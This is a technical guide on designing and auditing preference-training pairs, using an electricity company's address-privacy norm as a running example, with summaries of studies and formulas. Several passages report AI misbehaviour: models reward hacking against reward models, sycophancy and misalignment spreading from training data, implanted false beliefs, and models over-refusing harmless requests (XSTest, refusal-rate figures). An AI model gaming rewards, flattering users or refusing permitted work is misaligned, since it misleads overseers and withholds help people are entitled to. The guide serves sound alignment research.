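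Jiang and Merlo (2026), in *Analogical Structure, Minimal Contextual Cues and Contrastive Distractors*, used contrasting answers to train a small network on how verbs like "roll" behave, but did not measure the effect of the contrast. In each puzzle, the network was given seven sentences that followed a pattern and chose the next one from a correct answer and six wrong ones. For example, "The mat rolled into a pillow" is correct, while "The explorer rolled into a pillow" is grammatical but breaks the pattern, because the explorer had been the one doing the rolling. With only 100 of these puzzles, the network reached an F1 score of 0.95.

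Jiang and Merlo attribute this mainly to the parallel structure of the sentences, and scrambling their order did slow learning. They say the wrong answers helped too, but every version of the experiment included them, so the study can't show how much they contributed or whether a learner needs them. The results do support arranging examples so that a rule is easy to see, which situation pairs also do.

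A developer could separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. For the electricity company, each of the following runs would use 2,000 responses to a mixture of customers and strangers:

| Responses | Loss | Change from the run above |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 acceptable, each to a different prompt | SFT | – |
| The same | KTO | Loss |
| 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable, each to a different prompt | KTO | Unacceptable examples |
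| 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable, matched on 1,000 prompts | KTO | Pairing |
| The same | DPO | Loss |

Pairing halves the number of different prompts, so the fourth run has less variety than the third. If the fourth run still does better, pairing probably helped. If it does worse, the developer can repeat it with 2,000 matched prompts to see whether the lost variety was responsible. A pilot on a small model may also miss a benefit that a larger model would show. In experiments with models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion.

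## Removing irrelevant differences between the preferred and rejected sides

Nobody can carefully repair every pair in a set of thousands, so a developer needs to know which leftover differences a model will learn from. A pair doesn't teach the model to favor an irrelevant feature if both responses have it or neither does. If only one has it, the effect can still cancel out across the set, as long as the feature appears about as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones.

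### How far a lopsided feature can push a model

Pan and colleagues derive the model that would result if training reduced the DPO loss as far as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ is how often the response $y$ appears as the chosen response to the prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ is how often it appears as the rejected one. The formula has no separate term for quality, so a response gains probability if it appears more often as the chosen response than as the rejected one, whatever the reason.

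Suppose 80% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones are long, and the two sides are otherwise alike. The odds of a long response are then 4 on the chosen side (0.8/0.2) and 2/3 on the rejected side (0.4/0.6), a ratio of 6. Training multiplies the model's odds of giving a long answer by $6^{1/\beta}$, which is 6 when $\beta=1$ and about 60 million when $\beta=0.1$. If both sides have the same share of long responses, training leaves these odds unchanged for any $\beta$.

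The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other, which is not true of matched pairs. Without that assumption, the result depends on the pairs in which only one response is long. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response is long, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one is. If length is the only thing the model can learn, the best it can do is multiply the odds of a long answer by $(a/b)^{1/\beta}$. The same 80% and 40% can give very different ratios:

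| How the lengths combine | $a$ | $b$ | $a/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 48% | 8% | 6 |
| Every short chosen response has a long rejected partner | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Every long rejected response has a long chosen partner | 40% | 0% | no limit |

When the two sides have equal shares of long responses, $a$ always equals $b$, so the factor is 1 however the responses are paired.

Real training stops well short of this optimum. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$ on 465 pairs that each contained one refusal. The refusal was chosen in 90 pairs and rejected in 375. At the optimum, a model that learned only from this imbalance would have its odds of refusing divided by about 1.6 million. The trained model still refused 41% of harmless test requests that resemble dangerous ones. Training lasted only about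 175 small updates, and the test requests differed from the training ones. The formula is therefore useful for finding the direction of a feature's effect and for comparing features, but it doesn't predict how often a trained model will show them.

### Balanced overall but not within each kind of pair

A model can also learn a feature that is balanced across the whole set. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for a simplified model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. While the score differences are small, DPO pushes the chosen response toward the same margin over the rejected one in every pair.

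Suppose that in half of the electricity company's pairs, the rejected response reveals the full address, which makes it 3 points worse than the chosen one. In the other half, it reveals only the street, which makes it 1 point worse. The chosen response is longer in the first half and shorter in the second. A model that scored only privacy would give the chosen responses leads of 3 and 1. If it also subtracts a point from the longer response, both leads become 2, which fits the training objective better. So the model learns to prefer short answers, even though long ones were chosen just as often.

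Adding more pairs from the same source would repeat the pattern, so the remedy is to balance length separately among the full disclosures and among the partial ones.

### Counterfactual pairs and overcorrection

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features in reward models and in the data behind them. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. To isolate a feature, they had a language model rewrite a response to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Because the model had rewritten both versions, traces of rewriting couldn't explain a preference between them. Anyone who edits pairs with a language model can use the same method.

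Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models' rankings differed from the majority judgment 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. In 2,500 pairs from the models' training data, when only one response used a list, people chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model whose only input was whether a response used jargon would learn from that imbalance to score jargon just 0.18 points higher, so part of the models' preference for jargon probably came from features that accompany it or from earlier training.

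To correct the models, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o write it into the rejected one. After training on these pairs, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models had favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less.

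This is expected from the ratio $a/b$, because every added pair has the feature on the rejected side. If 100 pairs have a list on one side only and about 65 of them favor the list, adding 31 pairs with a list in the rejected response roughly balances the counts. Adding 100 would leave the list in the preferred response only about a third of the time, and the model would learn to avoid lists. A developer should count the imbalance first and add only enough pairs to remove it. Some imbalances should stay, since people may prefer a list because it's easier to read.

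### Labeling pairs as ties

A pair can also show directly that a feature doesn't matter, if its two responses are equally good and differ only in that feature. The label is then a tie, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart.

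The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, called Crome, combines ties with ordinary pairs:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should decide which answer is better, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing little else. The better version becomes the chosen response.
3. Crome attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair becomes a tie.
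4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those that it ranks wrongly or is unsure about.
5. A new reward model trains on the original pairs and the ones that remain.

Nobody has to name the spurious features, because the tied pair still contains whatever makes one answer look better than the other, apart from its relevance to the question.

The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are the accuracy percentages for Bradley–Terry reward models:

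| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Safety, ordinary | Safety, RRM | Safety, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 | 69.30 | 73.13 | 84.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 | 68.04 | 72.43 | 78.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 | 50.20 | 50.07 | 60.00 |

The gains on safety questions are much larger than the average gains. Crome also helped models that read both responses together, raising Gemma-2-9B's average from 81.22 to 87.84. On ordinary chat, though, it scored slightly below RRM in five of six comparisons. In another test that rewords the inputs without changing their meaning, the Gemma-2-9B version that reads both responses did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Every type of tie tested worked better than the rewritten pairs alone.

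Crome's unrelated questions must be used carefully when the pairs teach a norm. If a stranger asks about opening hours and the assistant replies with a customer's address, the reply is irrelevant, but it also breaks the norm. Labeling this reply as tied with an irrelevant refusal would teach the reward model that disclosure is harmless. The electricity company should make its ties from two acceptable responses, such as one refusal with an apology and one without.

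Training on ties is compatible with the earlier advice to leave out pairs of two refusals. The pairs that reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment always had one refusal labeled as better, so they always pushed the model in the same direction. In a tie, each response is labeled the winner half the time. The two pushes cancel out while the model favors neither response, and if it starts to favor one, training pushes it back. With DPO, this balance is measured relative to the reference model, so ties can stop training from making apologies more common but won't remove a habit of apologizing that the model had at the start.

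Some ties are much more effective than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the building's age, tended to favor the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. Each tie paired a winning hotel with a copy that took these seven details from another hotel. In a second task, the safe response usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test.

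| 500 ties | Hotels, accuracy | Emojis, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Picked where the model's preference was strongest | 92.1% | 68.4% |

The researchers first trained a model without ties, then compared the scores it gave the two sides of each tie to find the strongest preferences. This takes little computation. Making the ties was also easy, because the researchers had planted the spurious features themselves. They leave open how to make reliable ties from natural text.

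### When every refusal has the same label

In the extreme case, a feature appears under only one label. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found an example in the training data for safety classifiers, which are models that check whether an AI's response is harmful. WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

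Most of these labels are probably right, but a response can include words of refusal and still give harmful help, and the datasets have few or no examples of this. Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to developers often getting harmless responses from models that tend to refuse and harmful ones from models without safety training.

Classifiers trained on these datasets were much more likely to label a harmful response safe after the researchers added a refusal phrase to it. Adding unrelated sentences had far less effect. Two classifiers trained on data derived from a third dataset, Aegis2, were much less sensitive to refusal phrases. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses that offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject, so its safe responses don't all have to sound like refusals. The classifiers also differ in other ways, so the extra responses may not be the reason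 for the lower sensitivity.

The electricity company's pair with "I can't" on both sides helps protect a reward model from the same weakness. Edit distance doesn't detect this problem, because two nearly identical responses can still differ in the one phrase that always predicts the label.

### Auditing a set of pairs

An audit starts with a list of candidate cues. Length, apologies, politeness, formatting, opening words and the model that wrote each response belong on almost any list. Reading a few dozen pairs will reveal others, as will counting which words appear much more often on one side. A reward model's preferences are another source of cues. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, tested them by changing the responses, and identified six likely biases, which were more specific than "length" or "confidence".

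The next step is to count, for each cue, the pairs in which only one side has it. Suppose the electricity company has 1,000 action pairs and finds this:

| Cue | Only the acceptable response | Only the unacceptable response | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than the other | 560 | 240 | Trim or extend responses |
| Apology | 310 | 10 | Delete most apologies; add ties |
| Offer of further help | 150 | 140 | None |
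| Street name | 0 | 420 | Add acceptable responses with the office's address |

Chance alone will produce small gaps. If a cue is unrelated to the label, the gap between the two counts should usually be less than twice the square root of their sum. The gap of 10 for offers of help is within its limit of about 34, but the gap of 320 for length is far above its limit of about 57. The developer should repeat the count for each kind of request and each kind of violation, because opposite imbalances can cancel out in the total.

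Counting each cue separately misses cues that predict the label only in combination. The developer can check for these by training a simple classifier to predict which response is acceptable from the listed cues alone, then testing it on new pairs. All versions of an original pair should go in the same set, either training or test, or the classifier can succeed by recognizing them. Accuracy near 50% means the listed cues reveal little about which response is acceptable. The developer shouldn't give the classifier the full responses, because it could then use legitimate reasons for rejection, such as a disclosed address.

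The best repair depends on the cue. Rewriting suits cues that an editor can add to both sides or remove from both, such as an apology. For cues tied to the content, like street names, the developer can rebalance by adding pairs with the cue on the other side. Ties are useful when a model has already learned a preference, or when an editor can't equalize a cue without making the response sound odd. Joshi and He found that a model can stop relying on a relevant feature if the edits never change it, so features that matter to the norm must keep varying. After any repair, the developer should run the counts and the classifier again, since rewriting can add new cues.

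The labels need a separate check, which is easier if the developer records how each one was produced. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model answer fixed questions about each request and response, such as whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turned the answers into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decided which response was better. If a label looks wrong, a reviewer can find the answer or rule that produced it.

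When the same language model judged 443 of the pairs directly, it reversed 93 of the labels. Neither set of labels is a reliable standard. In a comparison with human raters on 182 requests, the language model wrongly marked 43 as asking for step-by-step instructions. The choice of labels still affected how often the trained models refused harmless test requests, which was 40.5% of the time with the rule-based labels and 45.6% with the language model's labels.

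### Cues that no audit will list

An audit can count only cues that someone has thought of. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers listed the behaviors that one model had used to get undeserved scores from its reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs aimed at these behaviors to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. But a model trained against the new reward model again got rising scores while its real performance fell, and most of the behaviors it used were different.

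Some cues may not be visible in any single pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training on preference pairs unrelated to sycophancy can make a model sycophantic if a sycophantic model supplied the responses. Removing up to 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible barely helped, although the same filtering worked well against other behaviors. The trait may be spread so thinly across the data that no group of examples accounts for it.

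Developers can change how they make the pairs to reduce such cues without having to identify each one. If the same model writes both responses and the same rewriter edits both, neither model's style can distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. Crome's ties also cover features that developers haven't identified, within the limits that a norm sets.

A commenter in a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* pointed out that ties depend on someone judging two responses equally good. If that person checks carefully, ties can make a model rely less on what merely looks good at a glance, but they can't correct mistakes the person makes even when checking carefully. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that "the house opposite the school" identifies a customer's home will approve a tie between a response containing that phrase and a proper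 refusal.

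## Preventing the model from copying the unacceptable example

Every action pair contains a response that the developer doesn't want the model to give, and language models learn largely by imitating text. Whether a bad example teaches bad behavior depends on where the developer puts it. The electricity company could use "The address on this account is 14 Mill Lane", its example of what not to tell a stranger, in three places:

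| Where the sentence goes | What happens to it | Direct effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected side of a preference pair | The loss pushes it down | Falls |
| Training text, with a label such as "wrong" | The model learns to predict it | Rises |
| The prompt, as an example of what to avoid | The model reads it before answering | No lasting effect, since no parameters change |

### Why a label can't replace a loss

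Suppose the company runs SFT on a text in which a label $c$, such as "Never reply like this", comes before the disclosure $y$. The log-probability of the text is

$$\log \pi_\theta(c, y\mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(c\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x, c)$$

SFT raises both terms. The label changes the context in which the model learns the disclosure, but the loss does not make the disclosure less likely.

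*Two to Tango* (2026), which covers safe fine-tuning, warns that ordinary training on harmful responses teaches them, and gives them a term of opposite sign:

$$g = g_{\text{new}} + \rho_{\text{safe}}\, g_{\text{safe}} - \rho_{\text{harm}}\, g_{\text{harm}}$$

The $g$ terms on the right are the gradients of the SFT loss on the new task, on safe responses and on harmful responses, and the two $\rho$ values are weights. Training moves the parameters against the combined gradient $g$, so the minus sign makes harmful responses less likely. DPO's updates shrink once the model separates the two responses well, but plain subtraction keeps pushing the harmful response's probability down, because the SFT loss on a response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Even with DPO, likelihood displacement can move probability to a different disclosure, so a lower probability for this sentence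 doesn't guarantee fewer leaks.

Training on labeled examples can also change the model's behavior when the label is absent. Suppose the assistant discloses the address 2% of the time, and training on labeled disclosures raises this to 90% when the label is present. If the increase in log-odds is split equally between the request and the label, half of it remains without the label. The odds of disclosure are then the square root of $(0.02/0.98)\times(0.9/0.1)$, or 3 to 7, so the assistant now discloses the address 30% of the time in ordinary use.

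Adding ordinary requests with proper refusals would stop the model from attributing the disclosure to the request. But the model would then learn to disclose the address whenever the label appears, which also isn't the norm. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that contrast helps a model tie a behavior to a condition, whether or not the condition is a good one.

### Training on text marked as dangerous or false

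*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested warnings directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on code with security flaws, some of it labeled with warnings like "DO NOT USE". All the training sets also contained clean code.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers with flawed code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Extra secure code, no flaws mentioned | 10.0% |
| Fiction and news that mention flaws | 23.3% |
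| Prose explaining the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Flawed code without warnings | 83.3% |

The model trained on warnings also put a warning in every answer. It had learned to write "DO NOT USE" followed by the flawed code, which is consistent with the equation above because SFT raises the probability of the label as well as the code. Telling the model to write secure code did not help.

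This is a small study of one model and one kind of behavior. The percentages are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 answers per condition. If so, the warnings could have reduced flawed code by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. Even a 27-point reduction would leave the rate far above 16.7%, so the warnings did not make the examples safe. The difference between training on prose about flaws and no training could easily be due to chance.

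Larger models show a similar pattern with false claims. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also pointed out which parts were false.

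Both notices weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. When the researchers asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models picked up on the notices and recognized that the documents were false. They understood the notices when reading the documents but did not apply them when trained on the same text. Mayne and colleagues report the same problem in *Negation Neglect* (2026), where training on documents that mark a claim as false made models more likely to believe it.

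These experiments used factual claims rather than norms, and they don't measure how often a model would copy a labeled violation. But a developer may want to write norm documents in the same form, with a bad response followed by an explanation of why it is bad. The evidence is a good reason to avoid quoting the bad response at length.

Rewriting bad text seems to work better than labeling it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts claiming more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Across three training runs on the false posts, the model repeated the claim in 15 of 36 answers (2, 5 and 8 of 12 in the individual runs), compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral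 text.

Correcting the count to 24 in the training text but keeping the misleading wording did not stop models from asserting the arrests. Similarly, replacing "14 Mill Lane" with "[address]" hides the actual address but still shows an assistant giving an address to a stranger.

Wrong examples are not always harmful in SFT. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work in which training directly on incorrect reasoning improved results on other kinds of problems. A failed math solution may still contain many good steps, but a reply that leaks an address contains much less worth learning, because the leak is its main content.

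### Asking for the bad behavior during training

One kind of wording did prevent the model from adopting false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained it on chats with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer supported the claim. Placing the same instruction before documents helped less, and simply labeling the claim as false in chats again worked only for the most implausible claims.

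Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role. Another possible reason is that the model could get the answers from the system prompt, which already contained the whole false story, and so had less to learn from them.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to behavior. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompt, so training is less likely to make it a general habit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way showed the behavior less under neutral prompts than models trained on the same responses without the request. But the developer has to know which behavior to request, and preliminary experiments suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training.

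The behavior can also come back under certain prompts. Another 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. When the training prompt described the assistant as malicious and evil, the models behaved well under default prompts. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehavior back, and "You write secure code" also did to some degree. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes another study in which prompts that resembled the training prompt triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

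Diluting bad examples with good ones has the same weakness. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the training data. Inoculation is therefore useful when a developer can't remove bad responses from otherwise valuable data. An action pair separates the bad response from the good one, so the developer can put the bad response on the rejected side of a loss instead of training the model to produce it.

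### Bad examples in the prompt

A developer can also put action pairs in the prompt without training on them. An early paper, *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (Gao and Das, 2024), gave models examples of what the user wanted and what to avoid, and asked the models to analyze both before answering. The bad examples came from labeled data, people or the model itself. On several datasets, including material from StackExchange and Reddit, this worked significantly better than ordinary prompting with good examples. However, the method added both bad examples and an analysis step, and the analysis might help even without the bad examples.

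*No Need for Explanations* (2025) comes closer to comparing pairs with demonstrations. On math problems, showing models wrong answers next to correct ones worked better than adding more varied questions with correct answers. On average, it worked better without explanations of the mistakes. Math errors differ from norm violations, but the result shows that a model can use an unacceptable example in the prompt without copying it.

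The main danger is presenting the bad example as something to continue. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put sets of eight bad answers, such as risky financial advice, into the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated topics. Fewer than 1% of its replies were misaligned when the bad answers were presented as documents, but the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same answers were presented as demonstrations from an assistant.

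Labeling questions and answers as negative examples kept them from raising the misalignment rate here, even though they had the same layout as demonstrations. An instruction to continue in the same style raised misalignment from 3.9% to 52.3% when the bad answers appeared as a log of assistant replies, and from 0% to 68.0% when they appeared as documents. Grok 4.1 was also susceptible to demonstrations, but several other recent models were not, so a developer should test the model that will receive the prompt.

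Prompts can still fail by naming the thing to avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes how some models answer "Paris" when told to name the capital of France without using that word. A prompt that contains a real customer's address risks leaking it, and an invented address illustrates the norm just as well.

*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical test, using agents that keep notes from earlier tasks. The agents had to recognize questions with no valid answer and either decline or ask for clarification. Averaged over four memory methods and two datasets, notes raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of acceptable responses to these questions by 11.3 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by 2.1 points. Qwen3-235B gained only 2.9 points and lost 2.5. Failed attempts were useful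 when the notes turned them into principles, while records of the agent's actions worked better when they came from successful attempts. For the electricity company, "check who is asking before reading out an address" would then be a better note than a transcript of the agent leaking one.

Learning from both successes and failures seems to help agents more generally. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents did better with notes from failed runs than with notes from successful ones, and best with both. But when the notes contained only extracted lessons, using failures alone also caused the most regressions, at 9.3% and 9.4% on two benchmarks. The paper recommends keeping the evidence behind each lesson so the agent can check it. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) also found the best coverage and performance with both kinds of notes, although notes from successes alone took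 fewer resources to use.

### Storing, labeling and masking the unacceptable side

Most accidental copying is avoidable through careful data handling:

- Store the acceptable and unacceptable responses in separate fields, and let SFT scripts read only the acceptable one. A script that turns each pair into two ordinary conversations would make half the data demonstrations of the violation.
- Put the label in the metadata, where the training code can use it to choose the sign of the loss. The words "bad example" should not appear in the response itself, or the model may learn to write them.
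- Keep unacceptable responses out of text collected for later pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%, so removing bad text is no substitute for supplying good text.
- In ordinary training documents, describe a violation briefly and show the correct response in full. If an existing document contains a violation, rewrite the whole passage.
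- If a label must stay in the training text, use it when generating responses too. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special marker throughout unsafe passages, then steers the model away from continuations likely to produce that marker.
- Mask every unacceptable response in SFT, including any in earlier turns of a conversation. Masking means leaving tokens out of the loss, usually by setting their labels to −100, as *Token Buncher* (2025) does for prompts. Standard scripts mask the user's messages but may train on every assistant message. If the assistant leaks an address and then corrects itself, only the correction should count.
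- Don't treat a masked label as protection. Slocum and colleagues masked a short tag at the start of their false documents. Their models then mentioned the false claims less often in unrelated conversations, but they still believed them.

Before a full run, the developer should print the tokens that count toward the loss in a few dozen examples, along with the sign of each token's loss term. If "14 Mill Lane" appears with the same sign as the refusal, the script is training the model to leak the address.

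## Testing the norm on held-out pairs

A test set taken at random from the same source as the training data has the same gaps. If every stranger in the electricity company's messages wrote by email, the strangers in the test messages did too, and an assistant that declines every email will score well. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed contrast sets to fill some of these gaps. Experts take an example from the test set and make small edits to it, most of which change the correct answer. If they change the stranger who wrote by email to a customer who wrote by email, the assistant that declines every email gets the edited example wrong.

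The "decision boundary" in the title separates inputs that call for different answers, and the edited examples lie close to it. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits themselves, without looking at any model's answers. Otherwise the edits tend to reflect one model's quirks.

They did this for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took one person roughly a week. The table shows scores for models that were at or near the state of the art in 2020. The last column is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers every version correctly, including the original.

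| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Statements about two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES | Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
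| Quoref | Working out who a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English | Sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The models' scores fell by 5 to 26 points on the edited examples. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder.

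The test of sentence structure asked the model what the last phrase of a sentence describes. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", it describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The model almost never changed its answer when the phrase changed, although it scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark for the same task.

### Reading a consistency score

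Suppose the electricity company has 100 test pairs, each with a customer who should get an address and a stranger who should not. An assistant that refuses everyone is right about every stranger and wrong about every customer, so it scores 50% on accuracy and 0% on consistency. An assistant that tosses a coin for each message would also score about 50% on accuracy, but about 25% on consistency.

An assistant that is right on 90% of each side makes 10 mistakes with customers and 10 with strangers. If they fall in the same 10 pairs, its consistency is 90%. If they fall in 20 different pairs, it is 80%. In general, when a model is right on a share $p$ of one side and $q$ of the other,

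$$\max(0,\ p+q-1)\ \le\ \text{consistency}\ \le\ \min(p,q)$$

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) derives the limits on consistency for a given overall accuracy and argues that where a model falls between them is informative. If mistakes on the two sides were unrelated, consistency would be about $pq$, or 81% in this example. A lower figure means the model often gets exactly one side right. If the only options are sharing and declining, this happens when the model treats the customer and the stranger alike.

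The sentence-structure and ROPES models had nearly the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%. If each model's mistakes had been unrelated to one another, consistency would have been about 30% for the sentence-structure model and 16% for the ROPES model. The sentence-structure model therefore mostly did not respond to the edits, while the ROPES model did respond but was weak at the task. Johnson and Marasović reach the same conclusion with an exact probability calculation.

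Consistency also falls as sets get larger. A model that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of each other, gets both versions right in 81% of pairs but all five right in only 59% of sets of five. BoolQ had almost five edits per set and IMDb had one, so their consistency scores aren't directly comparable.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, repeated most of these tests with Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on the original datasets. Consistency rose a lot on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, but was still low on every dataset except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, ordinary scores improved more than consistency did. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help on any dataset.

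More recent models do much better on a related test. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five logic questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Each family has a base question and four rewordings. Most of the rewordings keep the answer the same, but at least one normally reverses it.

| Model | Base question correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
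| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The two GPT-5.4 models look identical on the base questions but very different on whole families. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some". It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", which resembles over-refusal.

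Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The questions are also short logic puzzles built from templates. A model can nearly close the gap, as o4-mini does, but a high score on single questions doesn't guarantee that it will.

### XSTest and the two sides of refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies contrast sets to refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing the safe ones. For instance, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a program) becomes one about killing a person. The ten types of safe prompt include figures of speech, video games, historical events and requests for public information such as the White House's address. The table counts full and partial refusals together.

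| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

Llama 2 looks best on the last column alone, and plain Mistral on the middle one. Röttger and colleagues think the false refusals happen because models react to words like "kill" instead of the whole question. GPT-4's false refusals were mostly about privacy, and it fully refused 52% of questions about the personal details of fictional characters.

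Narrow training can still make newer models refuse many safe requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts it refused rose from 2% to 74%.

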